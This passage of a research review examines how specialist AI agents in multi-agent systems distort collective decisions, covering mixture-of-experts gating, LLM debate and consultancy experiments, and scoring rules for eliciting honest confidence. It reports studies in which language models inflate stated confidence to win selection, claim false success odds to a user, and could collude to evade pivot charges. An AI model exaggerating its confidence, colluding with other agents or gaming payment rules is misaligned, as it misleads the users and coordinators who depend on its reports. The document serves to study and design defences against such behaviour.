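- the general model and 14 fine-tuned specialists, with random labels;
- the same 15 models, with labels that matched their training.

Consensus was the share of agents giving the most common answer. When the general model had random labels, consensus rose by 3 or 4 percentage points over the ten rounds, depending on the type of network. This rise wasn't significantly different from the rise in groups with a single label. When specialists joined, consensus rose by 17 to 19 points. Giving the specialists matching labels made no detectable difference.

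This contrast arises partly because the groups started at different levels of consensus. With random labels alone, 65 percent of runs began in complete agreement, so their consensus could not rise. With specialists, average consensus began at about 70 percent and never reached the level of the groups without them. A safer conclusion is that fine-tuned models brought different opinions to the group, while role labels mostly left the agents with the same ones. The labels did make individual agents change their beliefs more in each round and reverse direction more often.

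Specialists also made influence less equal. Savcisens and colleagues measured an agent's influence by how far its neighbors moved in the direction it had just moved, minus the movement of comparable agents elsewhere in the network. Lasting differences between agents accounted for 5.75 percent of the variation in influence when specialists had random labels and 2.95 percent when their labels matched. Without specialists, these differences were very small. Some agents were therefore consistently more influential across statements, but most of the variation had other sources.

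These percentages don't show that the medical models led the group, or that any specialist promoted its own domain. The agents could not send arguments or rate importance, and every statement was about medicine. Fifteen different general models might also have disagreed at first and influenced one another unequally, but none of the four groups tested this.

### How a mixture of experts works

The "experts" in a mixture of experts are networks that work together as one model. For each input $x$, a small network called a gate, or router, gives every expert a weight. The model multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds up the results:

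$$y(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, f_i(x), \qquad \sum_i g_i(x) = 1$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is its weight. Large language models usually have gates in many of their layers. To save computation, each gate typically activates only a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word).

Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, built a simple mixture of experts for driving images, with one expert trained on daytime scenes and the other on nighttime scenes. Suppose the gate gives the daytime expert a weight of 0.8 and the nighttime expert 0.2. If the daytime expert gives an object a score of 0.9 for being a car and the nighttime expert gives it 0.4, the weighted sum is 0.80, whereas a plain average would be 0.65. The real system is slightly more complicated because it scales each expert's full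 set of predictions and then merges overlapping ones.

The researchers trained the two experts first, then froze them and trained the gate to reduce detection errors. The gate learned to favor the matching expert for day and night images without day or night labels. With one pair of detectors, the mixture scored 59.0 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 56.7 when both experts had equal fixed weights. A single detector trained on all the images scored 59.7, so splitting the work between specialists did not improve accuracy.

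In the best-known mixture-of-experts language models, developers train the gate and the experts together. *Flexible and Effective Mixing of Large Language Models* (Lee, Wynter and Ganti, 2024) explains that, despite their name, these experts don't specialize in application domains during training. A developer is therefore unlikely to find one expert for medicine and another for law.

Joint training can go wrong if the gate favors one expert early on. That expert then gets more training, improves, and attracts still more weight, until the others contribute almost nothing. Developers prevent this with load balancing, which adds a penalty for uneven use. One common penalty starts from each expert's total weight over a batch of inputs $B$:

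$$I_i = \sum_{x \in B} g_i(x)$$

If the gate gives the daytime expert weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on four images, that expert's total is 3.0 and the nighttime expert's is 1.0. The penalty grows with the difference between these totals. Engineers call the total $I_i$ an expert's "importance", but it measures how much the gate uses the expert, not how much weight the evidence warrants. If three of the four images really were daytime scenes, these totals could be right, and forcing them to be equal would give the nighttime expert too much weight. Pavlitska and colleagues got their best results from a different penalty, which discourages the gate from relying almost entirely on one expert for any single image.

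Experts trained together have little opportunity for advocacy. They do not submit separate reports arguing for a share of the decision, and training reduces the error of their combined output. If one expert's contribution is too strong, training can weaken it or lower its gate weight.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the nearest equivalent to advocacy bias is a gate that selects one expert too often. Suppose a gate sends 40 percent of questions to an expert that handles medical text well, although that expert gives the smallest error on only 25 percent. The extra 15 points would distort the answers much as advocacy does, but the gate would be causing the problem. A tester could detect it by forcing the model to use each expert in turn, then comparing how often each one gives the smallest error with how often the gate selects it.

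### Combining separately trained experts

Advocacy bias is a greater concern when developers build a mixture from separately trained models. Lee and colleagues did this by combining layers from fine-tuned language models. Giving every expert equal weight often worked about as well as training a gate, which helped mainly on math. Equal weights prevent a confident expert from getting a larger weight, but they don't remove bias already in its output.

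The base model, which supplies the layers the experts share, can also favor a domain. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a mixture built on a math-trained base did best on a math test, and one built on a medically trained base did best on medical questions.

The greatest exposure comes from letting each expert's own confidence set its weight. Suppose that expert $i$ estimates a probability $p_i$ that holding the app release is the better choice, and reports confidence $c_i$ in its estimate. The system combines two experts as follows:

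$$p = \frac{c_1p_1+c_2p_2}{c_1+c_2}$$

The company holds the release if $p$ is above 0.5. Suppose the security expert's estimate is 0.70, the usability expert's is 0.25, and each deserves a confidence of 0.6.

| Reported confidence (security, usability) | Weight on security | Combined probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.475 | Ship |
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.520 | Hold |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.475 | Ship |

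The security expert reverses the decision by reporting higher confidence, without changing its estimate or finding new evidence. Any reported confidence above 0.75 would reverse it. When both experts are equally overconfident, their exaggerations cancel, so the damage depends on how much their overconfidence differs.

The jargon study gives some reason to expect such differences. A system could run the general and medical Llama models together and use the answer of whichever was more confident. If the medical model were usually more confident, the system would use its answer for most of the 563 terms that only the medical model labeled as jargon, although the general model was right about 65 percent of them.

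A gate trained on correct answers could learn to discount an expert whose confidence is unreliable. Pavlitska and colleagues also describe earlier work on object detection that adjusts the experts' confidence before combining them, so that the most confident expert doesn't dominate.

### Questions at the edge of a domain

Even experts that are accurate and well calibrated in their own domains could mislead a system when a question falls outside those domains. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) offers a theory of how this happens but no new data. Mars argues that experts perform worse than novices on problems that look familiar but have different causes, because the familiar features prompt a confident answer. Mars draws on research into human expertise and extends it to AI systems by analogy.

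The theory distinguishes two kinds of failure. In one, a suitable expert exists but the router chooses another because of shared vocabulary. Mars gives the question "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?" If someone who makes cargo nets asked this, a router could send it to an expert on computer networks, which would give a fluent answer about traffic. In the other, no expert is suitable, but the router has to choose one anyway. If two experts have suitability scores of 0.2 and 0.1 out of 1, dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33, which no longer show that neither expert was suitable.

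Some existing results fit parts of the theory. For example, the medical model's false positives on words such as "elevated" seem to come from familiar context, though the health records containing those words were well within the model's domain.

The driving images are a better test because they include scenes outside both experts' training. On images taken at dawn or dusk, the gate relied mostly on the daytime expert. This was reasonable, since with one pair of detectors the daytime expert alone scored 58.9 on those images and the nighttime expert 52.3. On the full set of test images, the learned gate beat a fixed method of merging the experts' predictions in all eight versions of the system, but on images with no defined time of day it did worse than the fixed method in all eight, by 0.4 to 3.4 points. The gate may have learned rules that stopped working on unfamiliar scenes, as the theory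 would predict, but some of those images could have been ordinary day or night scenes with a missing label.

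## Experiments in which a confident report wins influence

A system that gives more weight to confident specialists creates a reason for them to exaggerate their confidence, and language models do so when a prompt explicitly states what they would gain. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1 when only the most confident agents would win a reward.

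### Six agents competing for two places

The experiment used 200 web search queries. For each query, six agents (two each running Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) proposed documents and stated the probability that their proposal was relevant. The researchers froze the proposals, the evidence and these first probabilities, then asked each model for a final confidence report. A higher report therefore couldn't come from new evidence or a better search.

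In the neutral condition, the researchers simply asked the agents for their confidence again. In the selection condition, only the two agents that reported the highest confidence would win a place and the benefit attached to it. In a third condition, the agents also earned a score for accuracy.

| Condition | Average change from neutral | Agents crossing the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0% |
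| Selection benefit | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection benefit and accuracy score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The last column covers only agents whose first probability was too low to win a place, and gives the share whose final report was high enough. When nearly all of these agents end up reporting a probability above the cutoff, the ranking no longer shows whose documents are likely to be relevant.

The neutral condition is an important control because the models' confidence wasn't stable. Even with nothing at stake, their second answers differed from their first by an average of 0.185, but none of those changes put an agent over the cutoff.

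### Why an accuracy score isn't enough

The accuracy score in this experiment was a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives an agent its best expected score when it reports the probability it actually believes. The researchers used a version of the Brier score:

$$S(r,y) = 1-(r-y)^2$$

Here $r$ is the reported probability, and $y$ is 1 if the finding turns out to be correct and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the security agent in the app example believes that its finding has a 60 percent chance of being correct. Its expected score is

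$$0.6\,[1-(1-r)^2] + 0.4\,[1-r^2] = 0.76-(r-0.6)^2.$$

The best report is 0.6, which earns 0.76 on average. Reporting 0.9 earns only 0.67.

This stops working when a report also decides who wins a place. Suppose a report of 0.9 would get the security agent into the top two, and that a place is worth 0.1 to it. Exaggerating now earns 0.67 + 0.1 = 0.77, which is slightly better than the 0.76 from honesty. In general, if a place is worth $b$ and the accuracy score has weight $\eta$, an agent that needs to inflate its report by $d$ to win a place gains by doing so whenever

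$$b > \eta d^2.$$

In the example, $b=0.1$, $\eta=1$ and $d=0.3$, so the agent gains 0.1 and loses 0.09. It would be willing to exaggerate by up to about 0.32.

Giving accuracy more weight narrows this range but can't eliminate it. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 4 only halves the largest exaggeration that benefits the agent, to about 0.16. The agent gets the whole benefit as soon as its report crosses the cutoff, while a small exaggeration barely lowers its accuracy score. When $\eta$ is 1, inflating a report by 0.05 lowers the score by 0.0025.

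Zhou and colleagues set both the benefit and the score weight to 1, which made any exaggeration smaller than 1 profitable. The models that stayed below the cutoff in the third condition therefore showed more restraint than the payoffs encouraged. The 51.6 percent figure shows that the models respond to a weak penalty, but not how they would respond to a strong one.

The sharp cutoff causes much of the trouble. Suppose instead that an agent's benefit rose steadily with its report, reaching 0.1 at a report of 1. With $\eta=1$, each agent would do best to report its belief plus 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. The order of the reports would stay the same, and an aggregator that knew the benefit could subtract the 0.05. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) showed that a steady benefit of this kind shifts reports without destroying information, but can't separate acceptable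 findings from unacceptable ones as cleanly as the best cutoff can.

For a system with a fixed bar, they found that raising the bar by $\sqrt{b/\eta}$ solves the problem. Suppose the system should accept any finding with at least a 40 percent chance of being correct, and acceptance is worth $b = 0.09$ to the agent. With $\eta = 1$, the system should set the bar at 0.7. An agent that believes 0.45 will report 0.7, because it loses only 0.0625 in accuracy by doing so. An agent that believes 0.35 would lose 0.1225, so it will report honestly and its finding will be rejected. The system therefore accepts the right findings, even though some of the reports are false.

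This doesn't directly apply to a contest for two places, where the bar depends on what the other agents report. It also requires a modest benefit. With the payoffs Zhou and colleagues used, the bar would have to be above 1.

### Taking back the benefit

Another remedy is to deduct the benefit from the agent's payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the owner of the hall and gains if the mayor expects rain. The mayor can pay the forecaster for accuracy and subtract whatever the forecaster gains from the decision:

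$$\text{payment} = \eta S(r,y) - G(r)$$

Here $G(r)$ is the benefit of the decision that report $r$ leads to. The forecaster gains $G(r)$ from the decision and loses the same amount in the payment, so only the accuracy score is left. In the app example, the security agent would gain 0.1 from a place and then lose it, leaving a score of 0.67 for exaggerating and 0.76 for honesty.

Boutilier proved that any payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting must be a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. A human expert might refuse to take part on these terms, so the decision-maker may have to pay more, but a developer can require a subagent to report.

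This remedy requires the developer to know the benefit quite precisely. If a place is worth 0.11 and the system deducts 0.10, the remaining 0.01 lets an agent gain by exaggerating by up to 0.1. Zhou and colleagues tested a 5 percent error in the assumed benefit using simulated agents that maximized their payoffs. Only about 15 percent of queries produced the same agents in the same order as honest reports would have, compared with 100 percent when the assumed benefit was exactly right.

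Deducting too much can also do harm by leading subagents to hide good findings. Suppose an ordinary subagent gains nothing from winning a place, but the developer assumes that it does and deducts 0.1. If the subagent believes its finding has a 60 percent chance of being correct and the cutoff is 0.5, it does best to report just under 0.5, which loses about 0.01 in accuracy but avoids the deduction.

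### Charging an agent for the place it takes

Zhou and colleagues proposed a more elaborate remedy, which they call audited pivot scoring. It pays agent $i$

$$-G_i - P_i + \frac{z_i}{\varepsilon_i}\left[x_i y_i + \eta S(r_i,y_i)\right].$$

The terms work as follows:

- $-G_i$ takes back the benefit of winning a place, as in Boutilier's rule.
- $-P_i$ is the pivot charge, which makes the agent pay for what its presence costs the others. It equals the value the others could have provided without agent $i$, judged by their own reports, minus the value they provide with it.
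- $x_i y_i$ is a credit for being useful. It equals the value of the agent's place if its finding is correct, and zero if the finding is wrong or the agent has no place.
- $\eta S(r_i,y_i)$ is the accuracy score.
- $z_i/\varepsilon_i$ allows for occasional checking. The system checks each finding with probability $\varepsilon_i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by $\varepsilon_i$ keeps the average payment the same however rarely the system checks.

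Suppose there is one place, with a value of 1. The security agent believes its finding has a 60 percent chance of being correct, and the performance agent reports 70 percent for its own. The security agent can win the place by reporting 80 percent.

| Security agent's report | Expected credit | Pivot charge | Expected accuracy score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
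| 0.8 | 0.60 | −0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Exaggerating leaves the security agent 0.14 worse off, compared with 0.04 under Boutilier's rule. The extra 0.10 is the system's expected loss from using a finding that is 60 percent likely to be correct instead of one that is 70 percent likely.

An agent that calculates perfectly will be honest under either rule, so the pivot charge matters only for agents that make mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues added random errors to simulated agents' payoff calculations, 18.6 percent of reports changed the selection under Boutilier's rule, and 11.2 percent did under their own. Boutilier's rule did about as well only when they gave the accuracy score roughly eight times as much weight. The charge also made the system less sensitive to a misjudged benefit. With the 5 percent error, the system still reproduced the honest selection for 46.5 percent of queries.

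The researchers also let the language models choose their own reports under each rule, using a tool that listed the expected payoff of every allowed report without marking the best one. With only the uncompensated accuracy score, 75.3 percent of eligible agents crossed the cutoff, compared with 51.6 percent without the tool. Under Boutilier's rule 2.1 percent crossed, and under audited pivot scoring 0.8 percent did. However, Boutilier's rule reproduced the honest selection for 92.5 percent of queries, compared with 85.5 percent for audited pivot scoring.

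Zhou and colleagues did not test either remedy on models without the payoff table, so a model that only reads a description of the pivot charge may not respond to it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) found that a model may not bid honestly even when that is its best choice, as in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest value. In 30 trials, Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The right bidder won every time, so checking only the outcome would have missed the difference.

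### Audits and collusion

Checking findings only occasionally saves money but makes the payments erratic. If the system checks 10 percent of findings, each checked finding has to count ten times. Compared with full checking, the variance of the payments at that rate was 15 times as high on the web search task and 30 times as high on a database task. In just over half of the cases, the system didn't check any of the six agents.

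Payments that vary widely can distort the reports of a risk-averse agent. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) considers a Brier-type rule and an analyst who thinks a project has a 75 percent chance of success. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50 percent pays 75 either way, which a cautious analyst might prefer. It isn't clear that language models have a comparable attitude to risk, but a developer who used these payments as training rewards would still be training on a very noisy signal.

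The system also has to check findings that weren't selected, because otherwise an agent could avoid being checked by reporting low confidence. This may be easy for a slow search page. Finding out whether attackers would have exploited a login flaw could take months, and if the company fixes the flaw, it may never know.

Some payment rules compare agents' reports with one another instead of checking them. Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* that learns over time how the agents' reports are related, while keeping honesty worthwhile with high probability. But like the comparisons described earlier, it needs agents with overlapping knowledge, such as several that label the same image.

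These remedies apply to overconfidence about findings, and only indirectly to the importance weight a specialist claims for its domain. A test can establish whether search became slower, but no audit or later event can show that speed deserved 30 percent of the decision.

Audited pivot scoring is also vulnerable to collusion, which Zhou and colleagues list as an open problem. In the example with one place, the performance agent wins with an honest report of 0.7, and its pivot charge is 0.6 because the security agent reported 0.6. If the security agent lowers its report to 0.4, the charge falls by 0.2 while the security agent loses only 0.04 in accuracy, so the two agents together gain 0.16. Agents trained on their combined reward might learn to do this without discussing it. Boutilier's rule doesn't create this opportunity, since each agent's net payoff depends only on its own report and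 the outcome.

### The database test

Zhou and colleagues also tested the rules on a task closer to ordinary specialist work. Six agents diagnosed 50 faults in PostgreSQL databases, and each ran queries to test its own hypothesis. After two rounds of sharing their findings, they competed for two places on the list of diagnoses to escalate.

With a selection benefit and no accuracy score, the success rate for the top two was 50.0 percent. The uncompensated accuracy score raised it to 62.7 percent, and audited pivot scoring raised it to 90.7 percent. The success rate of the first-ranked diagnosis rose most for faults with two causes, from 48 to 100 percent. For faults with one cause, it rose from 65 to 71 percent.

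In this replay, language models had made the diagnoses and formed the beliefs, but an exact optimizer then calculated which report would earn each agent the most. The 0.627 is therefore the result when every agent exploits the rules as well as it can, and 0.907 when every agent reports its belief. Real models exaggerated less than the optimizer on the web search task, so the damage in practice could be smaller. The optimizer also assumed that the other five agents were honest, so the test doesn't cover agents that anticipate one another's exaggeration.

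The improvement isn't evidence for the pivot charge, either. Boutilier's simpler rule led the optimizer to exactly the same selections on all 50 faults.

### Honest reports of inaccurate beliefs

Removing the incentive to exaggerate only gets an agent to report what it believes, which may be wrong. On the web search task, the agents' original probabilities had an average squared error of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 an agent would have scored by always answering 0.5. DeepSeek's error was 0.138, while the two Qwen models' errors were 0.575 and 0.528. If a specialist sincerely overrates findings from its own domain, its honest report will still be too high.

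Making the agents' probabilities more accurate didn't necessarily improve retrieval. Zhou and colleagues had the agents revise their probabilities through a collaborative procedure, which cut the average squared error from 0.414 to 0.198. But when the system then selected the two most confident agents, the quality of the retrieved documents fell from 0.453 to 0.364 on NDCG@5, a measure of how well the top five results are ranked.

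Suppose, for example, that two of six findings are correct. If every agent reports a confidence of one third, the group is perfectly calibrated and the average squared error is 0.22, but the system has no way to choose between the findings. If the agents with correct findings report 0.99 and the others report 0.90, the error rises to 0.54, but the system picks the right two. Selection depends on differences in the agents' reported confidence, which calibration can erase. A developer should therefore measure whether a calibration method improves the final choice as well as the probabilities.

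Good calibration also doesn't protect against exaggeration. In a replay with the uncompensated accuracy score, the optimizer inflated or shifted DeepSeek's reports by an average of 0.668, compared with about 0.2 for the Qwen models. A program chose the reports, so this difference doesn't show that DeepSeek was more inclined to deceive. A report has to move further when the honest belief is further from the cutoff, so an agent that correctly doubts its finding may have to exaggerate more.

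### Whether ordinary subagents want to be selected

The experimenters created all of these incentives. A typical subagent is told to review some code and report its confidence, with no mention of a reward for being believed. The neutral condition is closest to this, but it was the baseline, so it can't show whether the agents were already exaggerating to gain influence.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) separated exaggeration from honest mistakes by telling the model gpt-oss-120b its true chance of success, either 85 or 15 percent. The model then had to claim one of these figures to a user who would decide whether to delegate the task. It claimed the higher figure on 56 percent of the tasks where the lower one was true.

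However, the prompt encouraged this. It instructed the model to maximize its total payoff, labeled it "STRATEGIC" and stated that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth, so claiming 85 percent is closer to playing a game well than to spontaneous dishonesty.

In some cases the model didn't exaggerate even though exaggerating was clearly the best strategy, apparently because it underestimated the chance that the user would delegate, not because it was avoiding dishonesty. In situations where the user was certain to delegate after a high claim, the model estimated the chance at 68 percent on average. When its own estimates favored one claim over the other, it chose the more profitable one 95 percent of the time.

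Arghal and colleagues also used real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 outside the game and by 0.192 inside it. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139, so the model's confidence became less useful for deciding which answers to trust. For the version with known chances, they calculated that 71 percent of the harm to a trusting user would remain even if the user knew exactly how the model exaggerated. Cheap-talk models predict this same loss of information.

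Models don't exploit every opportunity to misreport. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules that match participants according to their stated preferences. Agents were mostly truthful under rules that gave them no reason to lie. Under rules that could reward lying, some agents gained by misreporting, but others hurt themselves by doing so.

A more direct test of ordinary subagents would tell them that a coordinator will read only the two most confident reports, without offering a payoff or instructing them to maximize anything. If their confidence rose above the neutral level, they would be acting as if they wanted to be selected. Swapping the security and usability roles would then show whether they raised their confidence more for findings in their own domain.

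### Training on selection

Training can make a model exaggerate its confidence even if the model isn't seeking influence. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) analyzed a model whose reward combines a Brier score with a bonus when a supervisor approves its action, where approval depends on the model's reported confidence. Suppose the model starts out perfectly calibrated. During training, it will try reports somewhat above and below its belief. Errors of the same size in either direction reduce the accuracy reward equally, so their effects on the average report cancel out, but the higher reports win approval more often. Training therefore pushes the average report upward, however small the bonus.

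The proof assumes that the random variation is symmetric and sometimes takes the report past the point where approval becomes more likely. If a model never produces a report above a sharp cutoff, it can't learn that doing so increases its reward.

Lovén and colleagues tested the idea by generating several answers from Qwen-2.5-7B for each of 100 tasks and keeping the answer with the highest combined reward. This selection improved calibration when the reward had no bonus for approval, but worsened it when the bonus was added. The inflated confidence was concentrated in tasks where the model's chance of success was below the supervisor's threshold for approval. Because the experiment selected among existing answers and didn't train the model, it shows the direction of the pressure but not how much a trained agent would learn to inflate its confidence.

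The closest evidence from actual training is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared small Llama models before and after they were trained for user satisfaction. After training, the models made explicitly positive claims in 84.5 percent of cases where the truth was unknown, up from 20.9 percent, and in 67.9 percent of cases where the truth was negative, up from 11.8 percent. These models are old, and pleasing a user differs from persuading a coordinator, so specialist agents rewarded for getting their findings adopted may not show the same increase.

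## Debate experiments, where models argue an assigned side

Assigning a language model a side to argue seems to be enough to make it overconfident, even if it gains nothing from being believed. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or another model. The experimenter assigns the sides, so neither model chooses its side based on the evidence. In many of these experiments, the experimenter also knows the right answer and can measure whether the arguments helped or misled the judge.

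### Both debaters expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes debates about policy questions among ten language models. Each debate had three rounds, and the models rated their own chance of winning from 0 to 100 percent as it went on. The researchers used four setups, with 120 observations in each (two debaters in each of 60 debates):

- Different models debated each other. Their average confidence rose from 72.92 percent to 83.26 percent.
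- Identical copies of a model debated each other. Confidence rose from 64.1 to 75.2 percent.
- Identical copies debated after the researchers told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent. Confidence rose from 50 to 57.08 percent.
- Identical copies debated while able to see each other's ratings. Confidence rose in this setup too.

Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances should add up to 100 percent. A debater with the easier side may be right to put its chance at 70 percent, but its opponent's chance is then 30 percent. The average estimate was 83.26 percent, so the two sides together claimed about 167 percent, much as the three release agents together claimed 160 percent of the decision. In 61.7 percent of debates, both sides put their own chance at 75 percent or more.

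The debaters who started at 50 percent are the most informative, because they moved away from the right answer. A good exchange can justify one debater's rising confidence only if the other's falls by the same amount. The ratings were private in most of the setups, so those debaters weren't inflating them to impress a judge. In the contest for two places that Zhou and colleagues ran, by contrast, a higher report won a reward.

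These ratings are forecasts of winning, though, and a debater can expect to win with a claim it believes is false. For a specialist, the relevant measure is its confidence that a finding is true. An experimenter could ask a model how likely a claim is before assigning the model a side, then ask again after it has argued for or against the claim.

### Why confidence might rise

One possible cause is that models trust an answer more when it appears to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers presented as their own and as the user's. Confidence across the options of a four-option question should total 100 percent, but it totaled roughly 198 to 315 percent when the answers appeared to come from the model and 135 to 243 percent when they appeared to come from the user. The effect varied a lot between models. On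 a set of math problems, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence was 30 points higher for its own answers, while Qwen3 30B's was less than one point higher.

Defending an answer doesn't seem to make a model doubt it much. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discussed questions about cause and effect. A model that defended its answer against the other's criticism didn't become less confident, and one that switched answers usually became considerably more confident in the new one. The prompts told the models to be confident, which may partly explain this. But confidence also rises when agents cooperate, and in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) it rose more when the final answer was wrong.

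The ten debaters are old models, and it isn't clear how far the result applies to current ones. The nearest recent evidence comes from *Blind Spots* (2026), in which models predicted whether they would succeed at two sets of command-line tasks before starting them. All of them were overconfident on both sets. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. Better models may therefore be less overconfident but still not well calibrated. These models had no opponent arguing against them, so the study doesn't show how much advocacy would add to their overconfidence.

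### Arguing for what the model already believes

A specialist's influence may also depend on whether the underlying model agrees with its brief. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested this with moral dilemmas and other questions that have no agreed answer. The researchers asked four models each of 300 questions several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 on which every model gave a consistent opinion. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides of each question, and a fifth model judged.

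All four models were more persuasive when defending the position they had favored beforehand. The same was true in consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions.

When GPT-5 compared the arguments each debating model had made for and against its own opinion, it rated those against as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and lead to more elaborate arguments.

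Another possible explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. Across repeated debates on the same question, it chose the same position 84.5 percent of the time on average, regardless of which models were arguing. If most of the models leaned the same way, debaters would win more often with their own opinions even if believing a position didn't improve their arguments. The experiment used only one judge, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

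Specialists built from one model may have unequal influence. Suppose the model, when given no role, rates security as more important than ease of use. Its security agent would be arguing for the model's own view, while its usability agent would be arguing against it. Even if both agents overstated the importance of their domains by the same amount, the security agent might persuade the aggregator more often, and the recommendation would drift toward the model's original view. Using the same model as the aggregator could make this worse. A developer could check for this by asking the model for importance weights without a role, then seeing whether the specialists whose domains it rates highly win more often than the others.

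When Carro and colleagues let the models choose a side and described a judge whose views opposed theirs, the models often switched to the judge's side. They rarely switched when given no information about the judge. A specialist with access to the orchestrator's priorities might tailor its report in the same way, which would hide a disagreement the orchestrator needs to account for.

When the second debater could read the first's argument before replying, the judge also strongly favored the second debater in five of the six pairings of models. When specialists report in sequence, the last one may have a similar advantage.

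### What advocacy does to a judge

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with consultancy using 121 claims about COVID-19, with 448 sessions of each. The 68 human judges, half of whom were skeptical of mainstream views on the disease, decided whether a claim was true before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy.

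Debate also gave the judges a better sense of when they were right. The average squared error of their confidence was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy figure is worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by always answering 50 percent.

But the researchers had assigned the consultant a side at random, so it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The results look very different once these cases are separated:

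| Consultant's side | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Incorrect | 230 | 61% | 37% |

A consultant arguing for the truth helped judges more than debate did, but one arguing for a falsehood badly misled them. Only about half of the judges who started with the right answer kept it after hearing a consultant argue against it.

The 60 percent figure therefore depends on how often the experimenters made the consultant argue for a falsehood. If a consultant is right with probability $q$, and judges respond to true and false arguments as they did here, their accuracy will be

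$$A(q) = 0.84q + 0.37(1-q).$$

This is about 61 percent when $q$ is 0.5, 70 percent when it is 0.7 and 79 percent when it is 0.9. A consultant that is right more than about 70 percent of the time would match or beat debate. Real judges would probably trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right, so they might do better than these figures suggest when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

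Debate has no such dependence, because one side always argues for the correct answer. Random assignment is still a sensible way to test how well a judge resists a misleading advisor, but it doesn't give a good estimate of what happens when a model recommends the answer it thinks is right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, and fell from 51.25 to 48.75 percent after a consultancy. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The final figures differ by about 9 points, which could be chance with roughly 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other.

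Debate was less reliable when the judge was a model, as an aggregator often is. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that might be due to chance. The researchers also gave some judges a false belief about the general topic. With such a belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent after a debate but rose from 11 to 21 percent after a consultancy. A debate always includes arguments for the judge's existing view, and this judge may have relied on those. A debate could similarly make an aggregator with mistaken priorities more sure of them.

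### When the advisor chooses its own answer

In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it prefers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested an intervention in this more realistic setting. The 192 participants answered questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban with help from a model that was right on three out of four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is close to a one-round debate.

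These participants were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others, but the improvement from consulting the model didn't differ significantly between the groups. Always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75 percent.

Reading both arguments made people more cautious. Talking to the model multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about three, compared with about five for participants who hadn't read the arguments. This caution helped when the model was wrong, but the model was usually right, so it more often left people less confident in a correct answer. People who read both arguments were also less well calibrated. A counterargument to a specialist's report is therefore more useful the more often such reports are wrong.

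In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used open consultancy as the baseline for a test with AI judges. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic examined the solution and could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Neither the strong model nor the critic had to defend an answer it considered wrong.

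Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The gains were 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points on a score that weights recognizing correct and incorrect solutions equally. One of the 14-point gains shrank to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairings. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted.

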